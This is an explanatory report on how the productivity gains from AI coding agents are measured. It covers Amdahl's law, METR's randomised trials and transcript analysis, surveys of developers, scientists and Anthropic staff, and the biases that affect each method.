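The first increases in coding speed produce most of the possible gain in total output. A model that writes code ten times as fast as a person is a great advance over one that doubles their speed, but it raises total output by only about 16% more, from 1.18 to 1.37 times the original.

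Faster coding can also create work elsewhere. If coding were twice as fast, four extra hours of review would cut the gain from 18% to 5%, and six would eliminate it. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a JetBrains report in which teams said that reviews were under pressure. *Faster code is not the same as better software delivered sooner* (Hale, 2026) covers another report, which similarly concluded that AI has not yet solved productivity across the whole process. In 2025, the DORA survey found that AI use was no longer associated with slower delivery but was still associated with less stable releases (TechTarget, 2025).

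The formula also shows how nearly all programmers can adopt AI without much change in the amount of software they deliver. If half of a team uses AI to write code twice as fast, the team's output rises by about 9%, and if everyone does, it rises by 18%. Once everyone uses AI, further gains have to come from better models or from using AI for more of the job.

JetBrains' *How Top Teams Scale AI Agents* (2026) includes a case headed "95% adoption. No faster delivery." Angie Jones, who had earlier tracked token use at Block, responded by getting engineers to hand real tasks to agents. At another company, Fin, pull requests tripled after a dedicated team tested the agents' skills on real cases and strengthened the automatic checks. These are success stories from a company that sells such tools, but they suggest that the surrounding process limits what a team gets from a given model.

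Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. But programmers now write programs they would not have bothered with before, and agents also help with testing and review. The 43% is therefore the most they could gain from speeding up one activity, and AI's total benefit to them could be larger.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used 5,305 Claude Code transcripts, all from January 2026, to estimate how much time the agent saved seven of METR's technical staff. METR wanted a cheaper method than controlled experiments, which were getting harder to run because many developers did not want to work without AI.

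For each person and day, METR calculated this ratio:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

A language model read a condensed version of each transcript and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful parts. METR measured the time spent with AI by counting the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person messaged several agents in it. Someone who was active in 18 windows, or three hours, and completed an estimated 12 hours of work would have a factor of 4 (12 divided by 3).

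The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest factor ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. An experiment in which people do one task at a time would not measure any benefit from running several agents at once.

METR treats the calculated speed-up factors as a soft upper limit on the gain in productivity. People choose tasks that they expect AI to do well, and some of these would not be worth doing by hand. In eight pull requests from one person that METR examined closely, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that would not have happened without AI. The model's time estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of people's own, and mostly too high. When several staff estimated their own speed-up, every answer was below the calculated factor.

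Even an accurate speed-up factor covers only the work done with the agent. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours coding with a factor of 4 and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of 8, so the overall speed-up is 2.5-fold. Amdahl's law gives the same result when coding's share of the time is measured before the speed-up, as 16 of the 20 hours, or 80%. Using the 50% of the day spent coding with AI would wrongly give 1.6.

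Epoch AI applied a similar method to OpenAI's public code for Codex. Three language models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an engineer without AI, and Epoch added up the estimates for 41 core contributors by day. In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of their working days contained work estimated to take more than 24 hours without AI, compared with 2.0% a year earlier. The earlier figure represents only two days out of 101, and the next two quarters, which have more data, give about 1%, so the increase was probably larger than this comparison suggests. The estimates are still an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

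### Depth of use and switching

A yes-or-no measure of adoption saturates just as a benchmark does. With adoption at 96%, it can rise by only four more points. Someone who asks a chatbot about an error message once a month and someone who runs three agents all day both answer yes, and both will still answer yes if next year's models are twice as useful to them.

Questions about how much programmers rely on AI leave more room for change. According to DoNews, over half of the agent users in JetBrains' survey had relied on AI for more than 60% of their development tasks in the past month. Hours of use are less informative, because slow agents take longer and employers that rank staff by their AI use encourage them to inflate it. Knowing which tasks people hand over is more useful. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 67% used AI to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy,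 run or troubleshoot live systems, where mistakes can affect customers immediately. A large rise in that 20% would be good evidence that the tools had become more reliable, or at least that developers thought so.

Once all programmers use AI, switching between tools shows which models they prefer. In the critical packages, commits that named Claude Code as co-author rose from 97 in December 2025 to 2,037 in March 2026, after Anthropic released two new models in February. The equivalent counts reached only 48 for Cursor and 2 for Copilot. Many of those programmers had probably used some AI tool already, so an adoption survey might have missed the change. Prices, marketing and default settings also affect what people choose, and if every company's models improved at the same rate, nobody would need to switch.

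## Controlled experiments with programmers

Programmers who switch to a new coding agent presumably expect to get more done, but usage figures can't show whether they do, because nobody sees how long the same work would have taken without the agent. Comparing AI users with non-users doesn't help much, since early adopters may have been faster to begin with or had easier work. In a randomised controlled trial, researchers randomly choose who may use AI, or on which tasks. Other differences between the groups are then due to chance and tend to shrink as the trial gets larger.

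In the best-known early experiment, GitHub researchers had 95 developers build a simple web server in JavaScript. Those who used Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant, finished 55% faster. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, the result of this two-hour exercise became the most repeated productivity figure in the field. A later experiment at three organisations found an effect about half as large, with the biggest gains among less experienced developers.

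*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) criticizes both laboratory and field experiments. Laboratory tasks such as writing a basic web server are unlike most software work, and models have probably seen many examples of them in training. Field experiments use real work but often count lines of code, commits or pull requests. AI can raise those counts without anyone getting more done, since a developer may write longer code that does the same thing or split one change into several.

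### METR's early 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR designed a trial to avoid these problems. Between February and June 2025, they paid 16 experienced developers $150 an hour to complete 246 real tasks in open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it.

Each developer listed tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the flip, AI could not change what counted as one task. When AI was allowed, they mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they could also work without AI. They recorded how long each task took, including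 the time spent on changes a reviewer asked for.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks. METR corrected for this using the developers' advance estimates.

Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Who, and when | Change in completion time with AI |
| --- | --- |
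| Economics experts, forecasting the result | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, forecasting the result | −38% |
| The developers, before each task | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

By these figures, a task that took an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, but the developers believed it had taken about 48.

### Why the developers thought they were faster

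The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time the tasks actually took, so they had a fair idea of which ones would be long. They were wrong only about how AI would change those times, and they did not correct this error even after many hours of using AI. One reason may be that a developer does each task only once, with or without AI, and so cannot compare the two times.

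AI may also have made the work feel shorter. Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of the developers at work. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output or doing nothing visible on screen. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could have made the work seem quicker, though METR found no clear evidence that developers had accepted slower work because it was easier.

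METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The first was the developers' over-optimism about AI. They were free not to use it, so they could have avoided most of the slowdown by using it only where it helped, but they would have had to know where that was. The second was their familiarity with the code, which left less for AI to add, and they slowed down more on tasks they knew well. The third was that the projects were large and complex, and the fourth was that much of what a contributor needed to know about them was unwritten. The fifth was that the AI was unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

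Inexperience with Cursor seems less likely to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used it before, but those who had were slowed down by a similar amount, and METR saw no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. But these comparisons involve few people, and METR warns against relying on any one of them.

The trial also showed how output counts can mislead. Developers wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected task time when they could use AI, which a manager who measured productivity in lines would have mistaken for a large gain.

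### How far the slowdown applies

METR said at the time that the result did not show that AI was useless in other settings, and that later models might speed up even these developers. The result could have been very different for small new projects or for code that a programmer doesn't know.

A reanalysis posted on LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, estimated what repeated trials might find if their true effects varied as much as those of medical and economic trials. The change in completion time ranged from −55% to +193%, so AI might cut the time by more than half in one setting and nearly triple it in another. The probability that the average effect was a slowdown was 66% to 79%. This is a reasonable warning against treating 16 people as representative of all programmers, although the range is wide largely because of the assumption about how much trials differ.

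The models in the trial are now several generations old, so the 19% is a historical figure. The gap between what the developers believed and what METR measured is more relevant today, because many claims about AI and productivity still rest on people's own estimates.

### The late 2025 trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex were spreading. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported these results beside the earlier one:

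| Group | Change in completion time with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Bowley (2026) pointed out in *METR's developer productivity research* that some people nonetheless shared the 18% figure as proof of a productivity boost. METR had called the data an unreliable signal.

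If both estimates for the original group were exactly right, better tools would have cut the time per task by about 31% between the trials, since 0.82 divided by 1.19 is 0.69. But the intervals overlap, the tasks were different, and six of the 16 developers did not return. METR believes that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, partly because participants said so in conversation. It considers the trial itself only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

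### Refusing to work without AI

The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, probably those who expected AI to help them most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to refuse.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part told METR that they were not submitting some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take twenty by hand, explaining, "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

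An invented developer with ten tasks shows what this does to the estimate:

| Tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 bug fixes in old code | 4 | 4 |
| 3 new features | 4 | 3 |
| 3 sets of tests | 4 | 1 |

All ten tasks take 40 hours without AI and 28 with it, a saving of 30%. If the developer holds back the three sets of tests, the other seven tasks take 28 hours without AI and 25 with it, and the saving drops to 11%. Random assignment doesn't correct this, because the developer removes the tasks before they are assigned, and a larger trial would only estimate the 11% more precisely.

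The error can also grow as AI improves. Suppose that next year's model writes each new feature in one hour instead of three. All ten tasks now take a total of 22 hours, so the true saving rises to 45%. But the developer no longer wants to write features by hand either, and submits only the four bug fixes, on which AI saves nothing. The measured saving falls from 11% to zero even though AI got much better. A series of such trials could therefore be wrong about the direction of progress as well as its size.

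METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for these developers. It adds that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error.

### Other problems with the data

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If people tend to give up on the longest of these tasks, the average time without AI is too low, and AI appears to save less time than it does.

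Time spent on a task is hard to record when a developer runs agents in parallel. Suppose two tasks would each take two hours by hand, and a developer does both in two hours by switching between two agents. If the developer records two hours for each task, the trial will show no saving, even though the work took two hours instead of four.

Programmers getting out of practice creates a bias in the other direction. The LessWrong post *cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI are now much slower without it than engineers were before such tools existed. In its hypothetical example, a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 now takes them 20 hours without AI. If it takes 5 hours with AI, people are 4 times as fast as they would be without AI today, but only 1.6 times as fast as they were in 2024. The larger figure measures how much a company would lose if its AI stopped working tomorrow,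 and the smaller one measures how much it has gained since 2024. The same loss of practice would affect METR's time horizons if METR timed new tasks with engineers who were no longer used to working without AI.

### How much the effect varies

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) uses METR's published data to examine how the effect of AI varied across tasks and developers. AI reduced completion time by about 6% in the whole sample. The reduction was 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The developer who gained most saved an estimated 25% of completion time.

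These differences give some support to METR's explanation. If developers can partly tell in advance where AI will help, they are likely to hold back the tasks where it would save more time. However, TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying several in search of a large difference, so the gap between 12% and 5% is probably exaggerated.

TFD then estimated what the trial might have found without selection. It assumed that half of the tasks and developers were missing and that they resembled those with the largest gains in the data, which gave an overall time saving of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that favour AI and does not offer this as a best guess. But the savings on the missing tasks could lie well outside the observed range, and reanalysis cannot recover data on tasks that were never submitted. The developer who complained to METR, for example, described going from 20 hours to 2,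 a saving of 90%.

### What other designs could fix

As an alternative, METR considered assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but those who depend on AI would have even more reason to refuse to take part, since they might have to do without it for the entire study. Such a trial would also need more people, because programmers differ so much in speed. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more developers to work without AI.

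Researchers could instead give everyone the same task. Participants then couldn't choose work that suits the experiment, and the results would be directly comparable. But the experiment would be less realistic, which is why METR had developers work on their own tasks.

Even a trial with no selection has to use some set of tasks, and the choice can decide the result. In its May 2026 note *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR distinguished uplift on the tasks people did before AI, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of their work. Take an invented programmer who works 40 hours a week and can either fix bugs or build small tools for colleagues:

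| | Value of each | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug fix | $400 | 10 | 8 |
| Small tool | $600 | 50 | 5 |

Without AI, bug fixes pay better per hour, so the programmer does four a week, worth $1,600. With AI, tools pay better, so the programmer builds eight a week, worth $4,800. The value of a week's work triples, but a trial on either year's tasks would not measure that gain. A trial on last year's bug fixes would show that AI makes the work 1.25 times as fast, and a trial on this year's tools would show that it makes the work 10 times as fast.

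### Comparing a new model with an older one

By November 2026, METR had tried a design in which nobody had to work without AI. For METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked all participants to speed up the same fine-tuning script, which further trains an existing model to adapt it to a purpose. They randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and allowed eight hours of active human time.

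Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 ÷ 4.4).

Comparing a new model with an old one tracks AI progress more directly than comparing AI with no AI. A trial against no AI measures the total benefit of every model developed so far, so finding out how much the latest one added requires subtracting the result of an earlier trial. That subtraction is unreliable when other things change between trials, as happened with METR's two, where the developers, their tasks and their willingness to take part all changed. If one group uses the new model while another uses the old one, the difference between their results measures the progress directly. Programmers also have less reason to refuse to take part, since even the older model is a capable agent, and it doesn't matter much whether they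 have forgotten how to code without AI.

The pilot does not show how much either model helps compared with working alone. Fable 5 would make people about 3.6 times as fast as they would be alone if Opus 4.6 doubled their speed, but only 1.8 times as fast if Opus 4.6 gave no benefit.

A speed-up of 1.8 also need not mean a much better result. Optimising a script usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out. Suppose people with the older model cut a script's running time from 60 minutes to 20 in eight hours, while those with the newer model cut it to 20 minutes in 4.4 hours and to 18 minutes in eight. The newer model is 1.8 times as fast by METR's method, but the final script takes only 10% less time to run. Choosing a different target running time, such as 40 minutes, could give a different speed-up from the same data.

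AI does best on tasks whose results are easy to check, and this was one of them, since a computer can measure a script's running time. Participants did not have to decide what was worth studying, understand a large unfamiliar project or persuade a colleague to accept their changes. One task also can't show whether Fable 5 is better for research in general or just good at this kind of optimisation. The 1.8 is best taken as a sign that the method works and that at least one kind of research work got substantially faster between two models.

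Using more tasks would help and might not be very expensive. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing engineers on about 50 fixed tasks whenever a new model comes out. It estimates a cost of about $10,000 per model if each task takes an hour with AI, or perhaps ten times that for experts in fields such as AI research. Using two or three engineers per task would give better estimates but multiply the cost. Each round would also need new engineers, because anyone repeating a task would be quicker the second time whatever model they used.

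### A forced return to an older model

An accidental experiment in 2026 gave less encouraging results. On 12 June, a US export-control order cut off access to Claude Fable 5, and programmers who had been using it in Claude Code went back to an older model, mostly Opus 4.8. Access returned on 1 July. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard that uses this interruption to study how much the better model had helped.

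Developers merged work at almost the same rate. Hua also looked at five model upgrades in 2026 and found no reliable rise in merged work after them. Adopting a coding agent made far more difference than which model it ran on.

The developers were not randomly assigned, but they did not choose when to lose Fable 5, which removes one common source of bias. The result does not necessarily contradict METR's pilot. Opus 4.8 is newer than the Opus 4.6 that METR used, so the developers probably lost less than the pilot's 1.8-fold advantage. By Amdahl's law, even a 1.8-fold speed-up of work that takes 30% of their time would raise total output by only about 15%. A smaller effect would be easy to miss in two and a half weeks of data, especially if reviewers were still working through code changes from before the cut-off.

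Merged pull requests are also a poor measure of how much a better model helps, because someone with a stronger agent may take on larger jobs but merge the same number of pull requests. Still, if stronger models greatly increased the amount of finished software, merges should have risen after at least one of the five upgrades. Hua's finding suggests that much of the recent gain in speed either doesn't reach merged code or goes into work that a count of merges doesn't capture.

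### Speed and understanding

Trials also differ in what they measure. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 different measures of productivity and related outcomes. A typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can support productivity, but that the evidence doesn't yet allow simple conclusions that hold in every context. Averaging the published percentages would therefore combine measurements of different things.

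A randomised trial of a coding agent shows how much the choice can matter. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) gave computer science students 50 minutes to build a small web game based on noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly. The others used a chatbot that could give only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The analysis covers 54 students.

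Students with the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements. The agent also enabled students who had done badly on a web programming test beforehand to produce games as accurate as those of stronger students.

Balepur and colleagues then asked the students about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a line changed. Students who had used the agent did much worse, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. In a final task, all students had 20 minutes to add features to their game with only the restricted chatbot. Those who had used the agent did slightly better, apparently because they started from more complete games. Among students with equally good first versions, those who had used the agent did worse.

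That last comparison is weaker than the others because it is no longer randomized. A student who built a good game without an agent was probably a stronger programmer than one who built an equally good game with one, and the test beforehand can only partly correct for this. The difference in understanding doesn't have this problem because it appears when the two groups are compared directly.

Someone who has to maintain the code for years could lose some of the time saved, though a programmer who will never look at it again may not mind. METR's trials would miss most of that lost time, because timing stops once the change has passed review. Both groups in the student trial used GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, so the results provide little evidence of how much today's agents speed people up. Students understood their code better when the agent had written it more simply, which suggests that developers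 of coding agents could reduce the problem by training them to write readable code.

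## What practitioners report about their own work

A controlled trial takes months and usually measures a single outcome, such as how long a change takes to pass review. Someone who uses a new model all day can form an opinion of it within a week and notice things that trials and benchmarks miss. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes a user who began to trust Fable 5 after watching it debug a program. The model took measurements, added logs and checked that the fix had worked before announcing success. A model that guessed the right fix would have scored the same on an automatic test of the finished code.

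Users can also say where a new model doesn't help, which a customer could not work out from a single score. On 16 November, a week after Claude Fable 5.2 came out, Mowshowitz (2026) judged in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that the model was not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but was worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks.

In Anthropic's promotional interview *Working at the frontier*, an engineer at the software company Cognition says that a jump in benchmark scores usually leads to weeks of argument about whether the model is better in practice.

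First impressions can also be too generous. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model in April 2026, describes several early claims by staff that the model had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up on these claims, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

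### Programmers' accounts of December 2025

Many programmers say that coding agents improved suddenly around December 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, is a useful witness because he had doubted them. According to *AI Made Developers 19% Slower. Then December Happened*, Karpathy called the excitement about agents "exaggerated" in October 2025 and still wrote 80% of his code by hand in November, but agents generated 80% of it in December. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced on 26 February, Karpathy wrote that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks".

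Domenic Denicola, who took part in METR's early 2025 trial, reported that the models used there had "strong but outdated or wrong priors", searched through files inefficiently and got stuck in loops on simple problems. Karpathy's main claim is that agents had become better at staying coherent through long tasks, which is roughly what Denicola found them bad at. The two accounts don't contradict each other, because Denicola was describing models from before December. He described specific failures, so anyone can check whether a later model still has them.

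These accounts are not independent, since programmers read the same posts. People also have time to try new tools during the December holidays. Some of the people giving these accounts have something to sell, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who also dated a leap to December.

Records of what people did can partly check what they report. Willison (2026) noted in March that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, had made 1,658 code contributions in a year, few of them between June and November and many more from December to February. These dates do not depend on anyone's memory, though he could have had other reasons to program more that winter.

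Karpathy's change of mind is good evidence that the agents got better, but it doesn't show by how much. Moving from 20% to 80% agent-written code is a poor measure of how much more work somebody gets done. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes. Karpathy said it would have taken a whole weekend three months earlier. If a weekend is 16 hours of work, that is a 32-fold speed-up, but it doesn't measure what the dashboard was worth.

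### METR's survey of technical workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about both speed and value. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months.

METR asked three questions about value. For the first, people estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. For the second, they estimated how many copies of themselves, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them. For the third, they gave a fraction, which METR meant to be the reciprocal of the first answer, so someone who would have needed two months should answer a half. The median value uplifts on the three questions were between 1.4 and 2.

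METR also asked how long the tasks that people had actually done would have taken without AI. The median speed uplift was 3.

For one of the value questions, METR asked the same people to look back a year and to forecast the next one:

| | March 2025 (recalled) | March 2026 | March 2027 (forecast) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median value uplift | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The ratios of the medians give a rise of 54% over the past year and an expected 25% over the next. Respondents therefore expected their gains to slow, even though METR's time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year. Both could be right, because someone whose agent can do tasks ten times as long still has to attend meetings and check results.

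The 2025 figure relies on memory. METR notes that it is close to what developers in its early 2025 trial believed at the time, so people's memories don't seem to have drifted much. But those developers were wrong, because AI had slowed them down.

### Why speed uplift exceeds value uplift

METR expected people to report more speed than value because AI draws them towards tasks that were not worth doing before. It gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website. Suppose the academic spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on ordinary work, at the ordinary speed, and 4 hours on a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand:

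speed uplift = (36 + 120) / 40 = 3.9

The academic would never have spent three weeks on the website, though. If it is worth as much as eight hours of ordinary work, then:

value uplift = (36 + 8) / 40 = 1.1

METR (2026) uses the term "Cadillac task" for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, lists some from the organisation's own work, such as diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and completely redoing a project's statistics for one sanity check. Kwa argues that the code written for such tasks must have some value, because someone who chooses to spend an hour with AI on a task that would have taken 25 hours by hand presumably thinks it worth at least an hour of core work. On that assumption, each hour of hand-coding that AI replaced is worth at least 4% as much as an hour of core coding.

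As with the bug fixes and small tools earlier, the gap also appears when all the tasks are useful. In METR's model, an engineer works eight hours a day on documents and pull requests, and the value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests). AI cuts the time for a pull request from five hours to one, and the engineer continues to divide the day equally:

| | Hours each without AI | Number a day without AI | Hours each with AI | Number a day with AI |
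| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Pull requests | 5 | 0.8 | 1 | 4 |

Today's work would have taken 24 hours without AI (4 for the documents and 20 for the pull requests), so the speed uplift on it is 3. The value has risen from √3.2 (about 1.8) to √16 (4), an uplift of about 2.2. The speed uplift on the old work is the lowest, at 1.67, because AI cuts those eight hours to 4.8.

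In this model, the value uplift always lies between the speed uplifts on the old and new tasks. That holds only if people know how much AI helps with each task and choose their tasks to maximize value. Someone who builds dashboards for fun could have a lower value uplift than the model allows.

The survey medians of 3 for speed and up to 2 for value are close to the figures in this example. METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value was not larger, because it expected to hear about many websites and dashboards. People may do less of this work than METR thought. They may also have answered both kinds of question from a general feeling about how much AI helps.

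### Checks on the answers

METR looked for contradictory or impossible answers. It removed 10 of the original 359 respondents for giving many of them, but only about a third of respondents gave none. The most common mistake was reporting work activities that added up to far more than the respondent's total time. Answers to the value questions were moderately correlated, although the two that should have been reciprocals differed noticeably. Even perfectly consistent answers could be wrong, because someone who overestimates their productivity can make the same error in every answer.

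Seven people had answered at least 10 on two or more of the value questions, and METR examined their responses in detail:

| METR's judgment | People |
| --- | --- |
| Overstated, judging by their public work | 2 |
| Doubtful, because their accounts don't fit what agents can do | 2 |
| Agents do an impressive amount of work, but the gain is probably in speed or quantity | 1 |
| Too little information to judge | 2 |

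METR could not confirm a tenfold gain in value for any of these people. Their answers hardly affect the medians, because a median stays the same if the highest answers fall from 10 to 3. They would affect an average more.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about the gap between what participants believed and what was measured in METR's trial, and METR leans towards thinking this made their answers more accurate. But they could instead be overcorrecting, or their work may suit AI less. If knowing about the trial does affect people's answers, press coverage of the next trial could change a survey's results without any change in AI.

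The median respondent also claimed they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. For a self-employed person whose income is proportional to output, losing an uplift of 1.4 would cut income by 29%, from 1.4 to 1. Losing an uplift of 2 would cut it by 50%. The median answer therefore fits the bottom of the range for value uplift.

Most respondents to METR's survey are employees, and their employers get much of the benefit of AI. METR did not know respondents' salaries, so it had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate them from each person's employer and location. Some people said they would give up more than their entire pay to keep access to AI. METR considers this weak evidence. Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey* (2025), an earlier survey of tech workers, found that people expected only modest falls in productivity if they lost access to language models, and that half used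 them for two hours a week or less. The two surveys had different samples and questions, so comparing them gives only weak evidence that people now depend on AI more.

The low response rate is the most serious weakness. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, though the rate was much higher among METR's staff and their contacts. Those who replied may have unusually strong views about AI. METR paid about 70% of participants, $200 on average, which probably brought in some people who would otherwise have ignored the email.

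### What AI companies' own staff say

Anthropic has published several surveys of its staff, and the reported gains have grown quickly:

| Strongest model covered | Respondents | Reported gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 (August 2025) | 132 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 152% (mean), or 2.5 times the output |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | about 130 | about 4 times (geometric mean) |

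The first figure comes from The AI Report's *Anthropic Study Reveals AI's Impact on Its Own Engineers' Productivity*, which adds that staff would not otherwise have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work. The Opus 4.6 figures appear in a comment on *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. The commenter calculated that Mythos was 59% better than Opus 4.6 for productivity.

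That comparison is unreliable. Only 16 people answered about Opus 4.6, and their answers ranged from 30% to 700%. Without the 700% answer, the average would be about 115%. A geometric mean also gives less weight to high answers than an ordinary mean does. For answers of 1.3, 2 and 8, the ordinary mean is 3.8 and the geometric mean is 2.8. The rise to Mythos would therefore look larger than 59% if the same statistic were used for both models, though the answers would still come from two different groups of people.

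Redwood Research's main complaint in its essay is that Anthropic did not explain what it meant by "productivity uplift". A fourfold uplift could mean that staff would need four weeks without AI to do what they did this week, in which case Cadillac tasks count in full. It could also mean that AI is as useful to the company as having everyone work four times as fast at everything, including thinking and meetings. Redwood Research guesses that the uplift in this second sense was about 1.55 times. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes an assessment by METR, which also suspected that the original answers were too high.

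Kwa approached the question from what staff produced. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. In a standard economic model of production, with no AI help on anything except code:

uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding)

If coding used to take half of a researcher's time, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is lower, at about 2.5, because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and some of the extra code is barely useful. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions. Estimates for Anthropic's staff that spring include 1.55, 2.5 and 4. They differ partly because of this disagreement and partly because they measure different things.

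Employees of an AI company know its models well, but they also believe in them more than most people do, and many own its shares. Anthropic has mixed interests, because a large uplift is good advertising, but an AI-driven doubling of the pace of AI progress is a danger threshold under its safety policy. Anthropic argued that fourfold individual gains amounted to much less than a doubling, because research also needs computing power, and that a doubling would take an uplift roughly ten times larger.

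Redwood Research's essay disputes this last estimate with a formula in which research speeds up by (labour speed-up)^0.55 when computing power stays the same. A labour speed-up of 4 would then make research about 2.15 times as fast. If research drives two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs drive the rest, overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast, and doubling it would take a labour speed-up of about 5.3. The exponent is a guess, but Anthropic has not yet published the model behind its own estimate. How alarming an answer of 4 is therefore depends on what the staff meant by it and on a calculation that outsiders can't check.

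### Scientists outside programming

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Nearly half used AI every day. They said it saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing 47 hours of work in 40, a speed uplift of about 1.18. That is far below the 3 in METR's survey. Part of the difference is probably real, since a better chatbot doesn't make a biologist's cell cultures grow faster. But the form of the question may also matter. A speed uplift of 3 in a 40-hour week is the same as saving 80 hours, and few people would say they save twice as many hours as they work.

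Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that, among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the time saved checking its answers, and 46% spend more than a quarter. If the seven hours do not already account for checking, a scientist who spends a quarter of them on it saves only about five.

Saving time also didn't always bring results sooner. About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. About 41% reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, while about 25% said theirs had shrunk. If scientists come up with ideas faster but can't test more of them, the backlog grows. It is therefore useful to ask people what now holds them up, as well as how much time they save.

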